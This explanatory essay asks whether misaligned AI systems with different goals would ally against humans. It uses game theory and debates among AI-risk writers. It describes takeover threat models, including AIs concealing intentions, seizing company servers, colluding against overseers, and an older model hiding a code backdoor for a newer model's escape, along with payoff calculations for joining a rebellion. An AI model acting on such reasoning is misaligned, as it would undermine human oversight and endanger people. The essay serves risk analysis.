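# Would AI systems with different goals hold together in a coalition against humans?

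## What is the AI coalition argument?

According to the AI coalition argument, humans could lose control of the world to artificial intelligence even if no single AI system is strong enough to take it. In this scenario, there are many capable AI systems, whose goals differ from human goals and from one another's. Several of them could defeat humanity together, so they agree to take power or resources from humans jointly and split what they win. Such a group is an AI coalition, and the resources and control it would divide are the spoils.

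Much of the classic writing on AI catastrophe dealt with a single superintelligent system holding what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. Joe Carlsmith points out in *When Should We Worry About AI Power-Seeking?* that this assumption makes the AI's choice very simple, because its attempt would almost surely succeed and it can ignore the downside of failure. An AI that can win only with help has to consider both the risk of failure and the share its partners would take. Carlsmith thinks humans may well avoid building a lone AI with such a lead. He is less hopeful about avoiding vulnerability to a group, because the main check on any one powerful AI would probably come from other powerful AIs, which might team up with it.

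The coalition argument is about worlds that contain several AIs of comparable strength. Whether such a world arises depends partly on timing. *The Polarity Problem*, a paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, compares the time the leading AI needs to prepare an attack with the time the runner-up needs to catch up and prepare a defence. If the attack is ready first, the leader wins alone. When the runner-up needs an average of 60 units of time to catch up, an attack takes 6 to prepare and a defence takes 3, a lone winner is almost certain in their model. With an average lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defence time, the chance of a lone winner falls to about 0.3 percent.

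Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer worlds with many AIs to worlds where a single AI wins. If one AI in ten shares human values, a single winner has only a 10 percent chance of sharing them, while a large population of AIs would include a good number of advocates for humans. This is somewhat reassuring, but much less so if the other 90 percent can form a coalition.

The AIs are hard to count because a developer can run millions of copies of one system. Carlsmith treats every copy as a separate AI. *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats any number of instances working toward the same end as a single AI. Counting by goals is more useful here, because copies that want the same outcome would have no reason to fight each other after winning. Carlsmith notes that identical copies might still be selfish,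 with each wanting power for itself, as clones of an egoist would. In that case, each copy should be counted separately.

### Joint strength and the premise behind it

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, gives an accessible version of the argument that AIs could defeat humans if they acted together. Karnofsky sets superintelligence aside and supposes that, around 2036, a company trains an AI that can do anything a human working remotely can do. He assumes that training it takes roughly $10^{30}$ operations and running it takes roughly $10^{14}$ operations per second, so the computation used for training could run one copy for $10^{16}$ seconds, or about 300 million years. After training, the same computing power could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population and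 over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The number could then grow, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and do research on using it more efficiently.

Karnofsky doubts that switching off the servers would save humans. AIs could recruit human allies to rent property for them, or take over a company's servers while appearing to do its work, and then build weapons and increase their numbers from a protected site. Until then, most of them would behave, much as a discontented population avoids attacking its government until it sees a real chance of success.

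Karnofsky openly assumes that AIs would work together against humans. In the Cold Takes post, he asks the reader to imagine that humans, for some weird reason, keep building AI systems that "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity", and he puts off the question of whether or why AIs would do this. He returns to the assumption when he considers the objection that AI in many hands would create a balance of power. He replies that the balance does not help if the AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against them, and that what matters then is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. He discusses how AIs would coordinate only in a footnote, where he suggests that they could open email accounts and write to each other.

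This argument shows that a joint attack would be dangerous, but it gives no reason to expect one. It counts all the world's AIs against humanity, which is correct only if they are all on the same side. Any AIs that stay out should be subtracted from the total, and any that help humans should be counted on the human side. The several hundred million workers in the calculation are also copies of one system, which is probably the easiest case for coordination. AIs with different goals would need a reason to pool their efforts. Carlsmith writes that anyone who predicts a coordinated takeover has to explain how the AIs are able to coordinate, why they would benefit when a deal with other AIs usually reduces what each one gets, and why they would choose one another over a lasting arrangement with humans.

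### Four stages, and three ways to fail

A coalition that took over and then lasted would have to get through four stages.

1. It forms. The AIs find one another, settle on a plan and some division of the spoils, and each decides whether to take part, possibly while humans monitor their messages.
2. It fights. Members bear costs and risks, perhaps unequal ones, and any of them could still defect, which means leaving or betraying the coalition by informing on it, changing sides or attacking a partner.
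3. It divides the spoils. Humans no longer have the power to interfere, and the members no longer need one another to beat them.
4. Its members live together afterwards, with whatever strength the division gave them, for as long as they last.

Success at the last stage would not by itself protect humans. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* describes a scenario in which two AIs agree on what belongs to whom and trade peacefully from then on. They could do this without recognising human property, just as humans made property law without recognising any claims by dodos. The AIs might even build a single successor to pursue a combination of their goals.

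Sceptics of the coalition argument often say that AIs with different goals would fall out. They could mean any of three claims, which have very different consequences for humans.

One possibility is that the coalition never forms. This is the good case, since no joint attack takes place, but it is not completely safe. A single AI might still become strong enough to act alone. Carlsmith also describes uncoordinated power-seeking, in which several AIs escape human control within a short period without helping one another.

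Another possibility is that the coalition forms and then breaks up during the struggle. A defector might warn humans or become an ally much more capable than they are. How much this would help depends on how far the fighting has gone and on what the defector wants in return. Humanity could also become what Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a "civilian casualty" of a war between powerful machines.

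The remaining claim is that the coalition would break up after it won. A reader replying to *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argued that Germany and Japan formed a coalition of necessity and would almost certainly have come into conflict had they won the Second World War, just as the West and the Soviet Union did once it was over. Even if this is right, the conflict between the West and the Soviet Union did not help the German government they had just destroyed. Similarly, humans who had already lost everything would gain nothing from a fight between the victorious AIs, and may well be worse off.

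So even if AIs would quarrel over the spoils after defeating humans, that alone doesn't make humans safe, because the quarrel would come too late to help them. The important exception is that AIs can look ahead. An AI that expects its partners to turn on it after victory may refuse to join the coalition, which could prevent the attack.

### Some terms from game theory

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The AIs in this scenario have what game theorists call mixed motives, because they all want to beat humans but disagree about what should happen afterward. Cooperative AI's *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit in an online course, gives families and workplaces as everyday examples of situations where people's goals are neither perfectly aligned nor perfectly opposed.

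In a collective action problem, everyone would gain if all contributed, but each does better by leaving the contribution to others. The textbook chapter *Collective Action Problems* describes agents who act rationally in their own interest and together produce outcomes that none of them wants. Suppose ten households need a flood wall. Each contribution costs the household that makes it 10 and gives every household protection worth 2. If all ten contribute, each pays 10 and receives 20. But a household that holds back saves 10 and loses only 2, whatever the others do. If every household reasons this way, the wall doesn't get built. Benefiting from a joint effort without contributing to it or sharing its risk is called free-riding. A rebellion against humans could have the same structure, with each AI system that takes part risking shutdown, and in that case the problem works in humans' favour.

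In game theory, a coalition is a set of players who coordinate their choices. Its members may hold it together with side payments, which are transfers from one member to another that make staying worthwhile for the recipient. For example, an AI with a lot of computing power might give some to an AI that has access to weapons, or promise it a larger share of the spoils.

The value of such a promise depends on whether the members can make enforceable agreements. If they can, cooperative game theory applies. It assumes that parties keep their bargains, and is used to work out which groups will form and how they will divide the gains. (A central concept is the core, the set of divisions that no group could improve on by breaking away.) If they can't, members can rely only on promises that the maker will still want to keep when the time comes. Suppose a strong AI promises a weaker one a third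 of the spoils. After victory, there would be no court to enforce that promise unless the AIs could build one. Without enforcement, the weaker AI has to consider what the stronger one will do once it no longer needs help.

### When would an AI join?

A simple inequality captures the decision. An AI joins the coalition if

$$p \times V > O$$

where $p$ is the chance of victory if it joins, $V$ is the value to it of what it expects to keep afterwards, and $O$ is the value of its outside option. The outside option is what it can expect if it stays out, which might be shutdown, continued service or a payment from humans. It also includes anything the AI would gain if the others won without it, and that is where free-riding enters. The inequality is a stripped-down version of Carlsmith's comparison between an AI's best "rogue" option and its best alternative.

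Suppose an AI values control of everything at 1 and values smaller shares in proportion. It thinks the coalition has a 0.5 chance of winning and expects to get a one-third share if it does. Staying out is worth 0.1 to the AI. Joining is worth $0.5 \times 1/3$, or about 0.167, so the AI joins. It would stay out if the chance of victory fell below 0.3, if its expected share fell below one fifth, or if humans could credibly offer it something worth more than 0.167.

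Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers a lone AI with the same 0.5 chance of taking over. If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from rebelling. The prospective partner in the example needs only a little over a sixth, because it would have to share whatever the coalition won.

However, an AI need not value a share of the world in proportion to the share's size. Forethought proposes training AIs for which each further unit of resources matters less. One of its illustrative AIs would prefer a 51 percent chance of about $394 to a 50 percent chance of universal domination. An AI like that values a third of the world practically as much as all of it, so it loses almost nothing by sharing with partners. But it also values a few hundred dollars from humans nearly as much, so it would stay out of the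 coalition if it were slightly more likely to get the money than to win.

A takeover can also be worth less to an AI than it seems, because its partners may destroy it afterward. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models one AI that earns a reward of 1 in every period until humans shut it down. With a 1 percent chance of shutdown per period and a discount factor of 0.99 (each period counts for 1 percent less than the one before), obedience is worth about 50. A takeover that removes the risk is worth 99 minus any losses from the confrontation, so the AI gains by confronting humans if those losses are below about 49. Saklakov assumes that the takeover succeeds and leaves the case of several AIs to future work. A small change to the model suggests why that case is different. If the AI's partners are as likely to destroy it in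 each period after the takeover as humans were before, the takeover is worth slightly less than 50, and the AI gains nothing even if victory is certain and involves no losses.

The inequality sets the value of a failed attempt at zero, though failure could be much worse than that for the AI. It also assumes that the AI acts only on expected value. *A Very Simple Model of AI Dealmaking* adds a separate term for habits that AIs pick up from human writing and for principles, such as honesty, that developers train into them. Either could keep an AI from rebelling even when rebellion has the higher expected value. The same habits could presumably also make it a more reliable partner.

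Most of the disagreement about AI coalitions is over what an AI "expects to keep". The AI in the earlier example has a 0.5 chance of victory and an outside option of 0.1. If its partners have promised it a third but might take everything once they have won, joining is worth $0.5 \times q \times 1/3$, where $q$ is the chance that they honour the promise. This exceeds 0.1 only when $q$ is above 0.6, so the AI would still join with nearly a 40 percent risk of losing everything to its allies.

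## Why would AIs side with one another and not with humans?

Many writers on AI risk expect AIs to side with one another. An AI might also do well by helping humans against its rivals, since humans hold most of the world's resources. In his essay *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals living alongside humanity. He thinks there is a "natural and obvious equilibrium" (a stable pattern that no party would gain by leaving) in which the twenty cooperate with each other and not with humans.

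### Twenty superintelligences

Yudkowsky defended this view in an online exchange that began in 2022, under an essay by Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology. Drexler had argued that people could safely use superintelligent systems they don't trust individually, by having many different systems propose answers and criticise each other's. Other researchers tended to dismiss such schemes because they expected the systems to collude. Drexler thought collusion depends on conditions designers can control, and that nobody had given an explicit argument that it was inevitable.

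Yudkowsky replied with what he called the standard argument. Suppose that twenty entities are much smarter than humans, don't want the outcome that humans want, and all do better if they all cooperate than if they all defect against each other. Humans would be arrogant to think they could keep the twenty defecting against each other, because the twenty will look for a way out and are much better at finding one.

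Drexler answered that this argument did not apply to the systems he proposed, which perform specialised tasks and need not have plans for the world. He also thought that dismissing a promising approach to safety requires something like a theorem, and that general remarks about smart entities fall far short of one. Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof. He granted that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would contain a defector, and that relatively weak AIs built with current methods might well fail to cooperate. But he asked what humans could do with weak AIs that would stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler proposed having the weak AIs design, test and help deploy strong defences before the stronger systems arrive.

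Yudkowsky and Drexler were partly talking about different AIs. Yudkowsky's argument is about very capable agents with their own goals, while Drexler hoped to get what humans need from systems that aren't such agents.

Even for capable agents, the argument is incomplete because it compares only the outcome where all twenty AIs cooperate with the one where all twenty defect. It leaves out the case where one AI alone defects and humans reward it. That reward could easily be worth more to the AI than a twentieth of the spoils. Humans and AIs would also do better if they all cooperated than if they all fought, so the same reasoning seems to favor including humans in the deal.

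Yudkowsky thinks humans couldn't join such a coalition because they can't model the AIs' thinking well enough. In his view, the AIs can model each other well enough to cooperate only with those they expect to cooperate in return. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that this would matter early on. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he expects early AIs to be messy systems that have to judge each other by their behaviour, using the same kinds of tools humans use. If he is right, the AIs would have no special advantage in trusting each other while humans still have most of the power.

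Christiano also points out that Yudkowsky needs two separate claims to be true. AIs must be inclined to cooperate with one another, and training must fail to make them useful checks on each other. Developers could, for example, keep selecting for an AI that raises compelling objections to other AIs' proposals, whether or not it has any incentive of its own to do so.

### A game with three players

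Jacob Cannell, who took part in the same exchange, thought Yudkowsky had the AIs' interests wrong. He argued that almost any ambitious long-term goal is easier to achieve with more power, so AIs that want to rebuild the galaxy in different ways are rivals. Cannell called their situation strictly zero-sum. In his view, such AIs might form an alliance out of temporary necessity, but they have no more reason to cooperate with each other than with humans, as long as humans have some relevant power.

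In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome (zero, in a zero-sum game). With only two players, whatever one gains the other loses, so they never have a reason to cooperate. The commenter TekhneMakre replied that two AIs facing humans are not in a game like this. In the following table, a player gets 1 if it ends up controlling the universe and 0 otherwise.

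| Outcome | AI 1 | AI 2 | Humans | Total for the two AIs | Total for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 1 wins | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AI 2 wins | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Humans win and shut down both AIs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two AIs' payoffs add up to 1 if either of them wins, but to 0 if humans shut them both down, so they share an interest in preventing the shutdown. If they remove humans and then flip a fair coin for the universe, each has an expected payoff of 0.5 instead of 0. An AI that would otherwise certainly be shut down would gain even from a deal that gave it a 1 percent chance of ruling the universe and its partner a 99 percent chance.

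This changes only if each AI regards the other's success as a disaster. Suppose AI 1 values its own victory at 1, a victory for AI 2 at −1 and the shutdown of both at 0. A fair coin flip between the two victories is then worth $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 0$ to AI 1, no better than shutdown, so it gains nothing from the alliance. Yudkowsky similarly said that AIs can cooperate without similar goals, as long as their goals aren't opposites. Cannell thought it would be easy to build AIs with opposite goals, such as one that maximises the number of paperclips and another that minimises it, although he did not think this would be a useful strategy. Yudkowsky and TekhneMakre doubted that anyone has that much control over an AI's goals.

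Cannell conceded that TekhneMakre was technically right about those payoffs, but he had a different game in mind. In his model, humans are a third player who could also win, and exactly one player wins in the long run, so the three players' payoffs add up to 1 in every outcome. He concluded that, before we know anything else, humans and AI 1 are as likely to ally against AI 2 as the two AIs are to ally against humans.

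Both are right about their own totals, but a fixed total for three players doesn't make every pair enemies, because any two can still gain at the expense of the third. In Cannell's model, though, the payoffs give each AI no more reason to side with the other AI than with humans. If all three players are equally strong and any two can beat the third, there are three possible winning pairs, and humans belong to two of them. If twenty AIs and humanity are 21 equally strong players, and any 11 can beat the rest, a group of 11 chosen at random would include humans about 52 percent of the time.

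A real AI would compare its chance of winning with each partner and the share it could expect to keep, rather than choose at random. Suppose AI 1 and AI 2 together have a 0.9 chance of winning and would split the result evenly, which makes the alliance worth 0.45 to AI 1. Suppose humans, as the weaker partner, would leave AI 1 with 80 percent of everything. AI 1 then does better with humans if their joint chance of winning is above $0.45 / 0.8$, or about 56 percent. A weak partner is attractive because it can demand less, but only if it is still strong enough to help.

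This limits how reassuring Cannell's symmetry is. He accepted that if AIs are vastly better than humans at modelling one another, humans probably have little relevant power and don't matter as coalition partners. So humans count as an ordinary third player only while they have something useful to contribute. Even then, much depends on what AI 1 expects them to do after the victory. If it thinks they will shut it down anyway, it gains nothing by siding with them, and TekhneMakre's argument applies in full.

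### Who gets to the negotiating table?

Thane Ruthenis argues in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* that AIs with no shared goals or loyalty to each other would still have a reason to side with one another against humans. Strong parties can often communicate with each other much faster and more fully than with weak ones, so they go through many more rounds of negotiation together. Each round is a chance to change the terms in favour of those present. Ruthenis thinks this is how oligarchs who hate and fear each other still manage to exploit a country together.

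A story about colonisation shows how this might work. Two industrial nations arrive in the territory of a pre-industrial tribe. The nations are old enemies and hate each other far more than they hate the tribe. A clever member of the tribe offers one nation the tribe's help in leading the other into a trap, in return for protection and a share of the prosperity. The offer is sensible, and the nation goes away to consider it.

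Before the nation next meets the tribe, however, it meets its enemy many times to argue over trade, treaties and the division of the land. In one meeting it gains a small advantage by hinting that the tribe dislikes its enemy. The enemy becomes more suspicious, which makes a trap less likely to work and the tribe's offer less valuable. After several more meetings, both nations know what the tribe is planning. The enemy then makes a counter-offer better than anything the tribe could offer, and the two nations divide the territory.

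In the AI version, a human offers an AI a small reward for informing on another AI. The two AIs are also discussing how to divide the galaxy, and the first might get an extra star system for keeping quiet.

A reader replied that colonisation didn't go like this, because the colonial powers fought each other constantly and many tribes took one side or the other. Ruthenis asked how often the tribes ended up better off for taking sides. The reader said that outcomes varied greatly, without claiming that the tribes generally benefited. In what became the United States, the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, and the reader thought the choice of allies was probably an important reason.

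The reply is a good objection to the idea that strong parties reliably unite against weak ones. It works less well as reassurance, since a tribe could choose its allies well and still lose most of what it had. The story also depends on the two nations having a lot of other business with each other. AIs that work for different companies might have much less to discuss, at least at first. Humans could also use their own AIs to negotiate faster, but that would help only if those AIs were really on the human side.

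The AIs could also shut humans out without plotting against them, like the two AIs in the earlier scenario that respect each other's property but not humans' property. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) similarly argues that even if AIs restrain each other, they might still act towards humans like a government that nobody can check, despite the hope that a variety of AIs would reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution.

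### Would partly aligned AIs gather around human interests?

In the scenarios so far, the AIs have cared about humans only as obstacles or allies. Cannell thinks that out of twenty AIs, some would probably be at least partly aligned with human values, especially early on. He expects these AIs to find each other because they all care about human interests to some extent. The other AIs might then form an opposing coalition, held together only by necessity.

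Cannell adds that such AIs could correct one another's mistakes. Suppose two AIs both aim to preserve humans, but one also aims to remove their capacity for pleasure and the other to increase it. A natural compromise is to preserve humans and leave that capacity unchanged. If different AIs are misaligned in different ways, a coalition of them could be safer for humans than any one of its members.

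Another commenter in the exchange still pictured the twenty AIs killing everyone at once and dividing the universe, even if everything went to plan, except that the commenter might like a small part of what they made of it. A partly aligned AI may not care about keeping humans alive. The compromise in Cannell's example works because both AIs do. If each AI instead valued a different fragment of human culture and put little weight on living people, they could agree to preserve those fragments without keeping people alive.

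### Do AIs with similar training have similar aims?

Cannell's hope depends on AIs having different flaws. If similar training gives them similar flaws, those flaws won't cancel out in a compromise. The AIs would also have a reason to help one another without bargaining.

Some evidence suggests that models' preferences become more alike as the models grow. *Utility Engineering* (2025) estimated how much different models value a range of outcomes and found that the correlations between pairs of models rose substantially with scale, across model classes. The paper suggests that shared pre-training data, the text from which models first learn, is a driving factor. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) found that models' ratings of values such as fairness and safety correlated strongly within model families and sometimes between them.

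In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) turned 3,000 Reddit dilemmas about work, money and relationships into multiple-choice questions. Each answer expressed one of ten basic values, such as security, power or benevolence. They then counted how often ten American and Chinese models from 2024 and 2025 chose each value. The counts for every pair of models had a correlation of at least 0.99, while correlations between pairs of the 47 American participants ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

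Some of this difference is probably noise, because each person answered only about 110 questions while most of the models answered all 15,000. The average human profile and the average model profile also had a correlation of 0.99, which matters more for the coalition argument. The models had stronger preferences than the humans but ranked the values in nearly the same order. If AIs resemble each other because they all resemble the average human, their similarity is no reason for them to side against humans.

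Similar answers to questions about everyday dilemmas may also be weak evidence of what AIs would do with power. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.32 between the values that models endorsed in a questionnaire and the values behind their choices in the dilemmas. The correlation was also low for humans, at 0.41. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's deployment setting can shift its preferences far more than a change of wording does. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes stayed mostly stable, but the rates at which models would trade one outcome for another changed by large factors. Two copies of one model might therefore have somewhat different preferences if they have different jobs.

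Two AIs can also have very similar values and still be rivals, like Carlsmith's selfish copies. Whether they take the same side depends on whether they want the same state of the world, and none of these studies tests that directly.

### Helping another AI in the hope of repayment

AIs could also help each other without sharing any goals. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives the example of an older model writing code that a newer model will later use. The older model has no prospect of escaping human control, but it could hide a backdoor in the code that would let the newer one escape. It might do so because the newer model could then take over and use some of its power to advance the older model's goals.

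This would let AIs that never meet coordinate, and the older model would not have to preserve its own goals through training or gain power itself. But by the time the newer model can use the backdoor, it already has everything it wants from the older one and can refuse to give anything in return. Yudkowsky thinks sufficiently good reasoners could solve this problem by predicting each other's choices. Carlsmith takes the possibility seriously, but thinks Yudkowsky assumes too quickly that the relevant AIs will be capable of it. He also thinks it far from obvious that somewhat superhuman AIs would all unite against humans in a world that humans still control.

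Carlsmith is more worried about similar values, because AIs that share them wouldn't need anything in return for helping one another. He expects one model's values to be closer to those of its successor, or of a model that another company trained in a similar way, than to those of any given human. But he thinks different kinds of training could make AIs' motives diverge, perhaps more than human motives do. He also considers AIs that are loyal to AIs as a group, whatever those AIs want, but he sees no strong reason to expect such a specific goal.

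A made-up example shows why similar values could matter so much. Suppose the older model thinks its backdoor has a 10 percent chance of leading to a successful takeover, and that the newer model would then have a 20 percent chance of returning the favour by giving it a tenth of everything. If control of everything is worth 1 to the older model, the backdoor is worth $0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.002$. Now suppose the newer model's goals are close enough to the older model's that the older model would value the newer one's rule at 0.3. The backdoor is then worth $0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.03$, fifteen times as much, even if the newer model promises nothing in return. If humans could credibly offer the older model something worth 0.01 for staying honest, that would be enough in the first case but not in the second.

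## Would each AI leave the risk to the others?

AIs that would all gain from defeating humans might still not attack, because each could prefer that the others take the risk. The economist Mancur Olson made this kind of problem famous in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Social scientists had often assumed that a group with a common interest would act on it, much as a single person would.

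Olson's dictionary article *collective action* (2008) gives the example of farmers who would all benefit from a tariff on imported crops. Like the households that need a flood wall, each farmer does better by keeping his money, since his lobbying dues almost certainly won't decide whether the tariff passes. Olson thought this explains why no major country has a consumer organisation that most consumers belong to, and why the unemployed don't organise anywhere, though both groups have plenty to gain.

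Members of a small group are less likely to leave the work to others. If two firms would gain equally from a tax loophole, each gets half the benefit of any lobbying it does, and each notices if the other stops. In a group of a million, a member gets a millionth of the benefit of its own work, and nobody notices whether it contributes.

### Ten AIs and a thousand

Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït (2024), in *Revolutions and rational choice*, reduce the decision to join a rebellion to a simple comparison. The rebellion might win without the person who is deciding, or lose even with their help. Either way, joining has a cost and changes nothing. It makes a difference only if the two sides are so evenly matched that one more rebel tips the balance. By the same reasoning, an AI should contribute only if

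$$\Delta p \times V > C$$

where $\Delta p$ is the rise in the chance of success due to its own effort, $V$ is its gain from success and $C$ is its cost of contributing. An AI that joins expects $p \times V - C$. An AI that stays out still expects $(p - \Delta p) \times V$, because the others may win without it. The rule is the difference between the two.

Suppose ten AIs each value freedom from human control at 1. Each AI that contributes takes an expected loss of 0.02, mostly because humans might catch it and shut it down. Each contributor adds 5 percentage points to the chance of winning, so all ten together have a 50 percent chance. The expected gain from contributing is $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$, which is more than the 0.02 loss, so each AI contributes even if it expects no others to.

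Suppose that 1,000 AIs together have the same 50 percent chance. Each adds only 0.05 percentage points, so contributing is worth 0.0005 to it, a fortieth of the 0.02 it would give up. None of them contributes, although they would all be much better off if each gave up 0.02 for an even chance of freedom. With these numbers, the rebellion never starts if there are 25 or more AIs.

Even ten AIs would probably do less than would be best for the group. Suppose each could make a further effort that lowers its own payoff by 0.02 and raises the chance of success by 1 percentage point. The higher chance is worth 0.01 to the AI making the effort but 0.1 to all ten together, so each holds back unless they make a deal. Olson thinks small groups normally reach such deals if they have time to bargain, because each member's choice visibly affects the rest.

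### When one AI has much more influence

The AIs in this example are equally strong and equally keen to win. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) models military alliances whose members differ. In its simplest model, Big Atlantis values defence more than Little Atlantis does and would buy more of it if each country were alone. As allies, Big Atlantis still buys that amount. Since that is more than Little Atlantis would have bought for itself, Little Atlantis buys nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small".

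Real alliances are less extreme. In 1964 the United States spent 9 percent of its national product on defence, while Luxembourg spent 1.7 percent. Across 14 NATO members, Olson and Zeckhauser found a rank correlation of 0.49 between the size of an economy and the share spent on defence. That is a moderate correlation in a small sample, and Portugal was a big exception, with the second-smallest economy and the second-highest share. Portugal was fighting an independence movement in Angola, so its army served a purpose unrelated to NATO.

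A coalition of 1,000 AIs could be just as lopsided. If one AI runs so much of the world's computing that it alone can raise the chance of success by 10 percentage points, its effort is worth 0.1, five times what it gives up by making that effort. It would rebel whatever the other 999 did, and they could stay out and hope it won. Large numbers protect humans only if no single AI has that much influence.

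Olson and Zeckhauser add two qualifications that are bad news for humans. In an all-out war, allies may not cut back when their partners do more. Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 while American strength grew, and AIs that expected humans to shut them down after a defeat might do the same. Allies that distrust each other may also build larger forces in case they later fight each other, so an alliance can lose much of its unity and still work reasonably well. AIs that expected to fight each other after defeating humans might arm more heavily, and they could use those weapons on humans first.

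### The paradox of revolution

The economist Gordon Tullock applied Olson's logic to uprisings in *The paradox of revolution* (1971). A better government benefits people who stayed at home during the revolution as much as those who fought for it. But a ruthless ruler can single out those who took part for punishment, according to Econlib's account of Tullock's work. Tullock concluded that people rebel only if they expect a large personal reward, such as a job in the new government.

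If this is right, dictators have little to fear from the general public, however badly they treat it. *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution* (Apolte, 2015) explains that Tullock saw the danger in the small circle around the dictator, whose members are influential enough to affect the outcome and can expect good positions afterwards. He therefore considered coups the rule and popular revolutions mostly myth. The equivalent for AI would be a plot among a few systems in important positions, such as those that run data centres or monitor other AIs. The free-rider problem offers much less protection against such a plot than against a mass uprising.

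Tullock's argument also depends on humans punishing only the rebels, since $C$ is what an AI loses by joining beyond what it would lose by staying out. If humans would respond to a plot by shutting down every AI, an AI that stayed out would be in nearly as much danger as one that joined. $C$ could then fall below the 0.0005 that contributing is worth to one of a thousand AIs. Free-riding among AIs helps humans only if humans can tell which AIs stayed out and those AIs expect to be spared.

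Mass revolutions do happen, though, and Courtois and colleagues think fifty years of work on the paradox has not fully explained them. One reason may be that people don't rebel only for what they will get. Courtois and colleagues cite research on Salvadoran peasants, some of whom joined the rebels out of moral outrage and valued taking part whether or not it made victory more likely. It is hard to know if AIs would have motives like this. They learn from human writing, which contains a lot of admiration for rebels. But an AI that cares only about results has no reason to take part in a rebellion it can't affect.

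### Freedom is shared, but resources can be reserved

Olson's own solution was selective incentives, rewards or punishments that depend on whether a member has contributed. Trade unions, for example, often make membership a condition of employment. Samuel Popkin's study of Vietnam, which Courtois and colleagues discuss, describes political and religious movements that represented peasants in disputes with landlords and helped get their rents reduced, but only for peasants who joined.

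An AI coalition could offer its members a share of the spoils. Freedom from human control would go to every AI, including those that did nothing, but the winners could keep captured computing power, energy and land for themselves. If $F$ is the value of freedom to an AI and $S$ is the value of the share it gets only by taking part, joining is worthwhile if

$$\Delta p \times F + p \times S > C$$

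The AI may get freedom even if it stays out of the coalition, so it multiplies the value of freedom by the small amount that joining would raise the chance of victory. It can get the reserved share only by joining, so it multiplies the value of that share by the full chance of victory.

In the example with 1,000 AIs, $F$ is 1, $\Delta p$ is 0.0005, $p$ is 0.5 and $C$ is 0.02, so joining is worthwhile if $S$ is above 0.039. A reward worth about 4 percent as much as freedom is enough to end the free-riding. However, the coalition can give rewards only if it wins. If the AIs thought they had only a 5 percent chance of winning, $S$ would have to be above 0.39.

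Reserving spoils for members also gives them something to fight over. One AI's freedom from human control doesn't reduce another's, but a data centre that goes to one AI is lost to its partners, and every new member leaves less for the rest. An AI may also doubt that its partners will give it the share they promised. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, observes that revolutionary governments invariably turn to repression, including against people who risked their lives for the revolution.

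AIs that stayed out may not fully share in the freedom either. The AIs that defeated humans might be strong enough to destroy them, or to control them in place of humans. If the AIs foresaw this, free-riding would look much less attractive, and the rebels could make the threat without using any resources until they had won.

Someone still has to organise the rewards and threats. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that selective incentives require an existing group to provide them, and the first members of that group have to agree on a strategy, find resources and face repression before they have anything to offer. Courtois and colleagues call this the first-mover paradox.

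Popkin's evidence suggests that organisation matters a great deal. Around 1900, thirty thousand people died in a famine in central Vietnam without widespread protest. Peasants in the same area revolted during a less severe famine in 1930–31, when more than 300 Communists were there to organise them. Humans could solve the first-mover problem for AIs by accident, because a company that puts thousands of AIs to work in teams also gives them a way to communicate, a division of labour and perhaps a chain of command.

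### Waiting for others to move

Rebelling may become safer as more AIs join, since humans can shut down a few AIs more easily than thousands. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) models such decisions by giving each person a threshold, which is the number or proportion of others who have to act before that person finds it worthwhile to join them.

Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, one with a threshold of 0, one with a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. This brings in the person with a threshold of 1, the two of them bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, and an observer could not tell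 in advance which one would riot.

Kuran used a similar model to explain why some revolutions surprise everyone. People who dislike their government hide it while the opposition seems weak, so nobody knows how many would join a revolt. In September 1977, a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but he fell 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, had privately doubted that it would succeed. In one of Kuran's numerical examples, nobody publicly supports the opposition if people expect its support to be below 20 percent, and everyone joins once they expect it to be higher.

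AIs that all behave well might be in a similar state, so their good behaviour would be only weak evidence that a rebellion couldn't spread. But if they hide their intentions from humans, they probably hide them from each other too, which makes it very risky to rebel first. Courtois and colleagues see a contradiction in Kuran's account, because if people know nothing about what others privately want, the first protester has no reason to expect anyone to follow.

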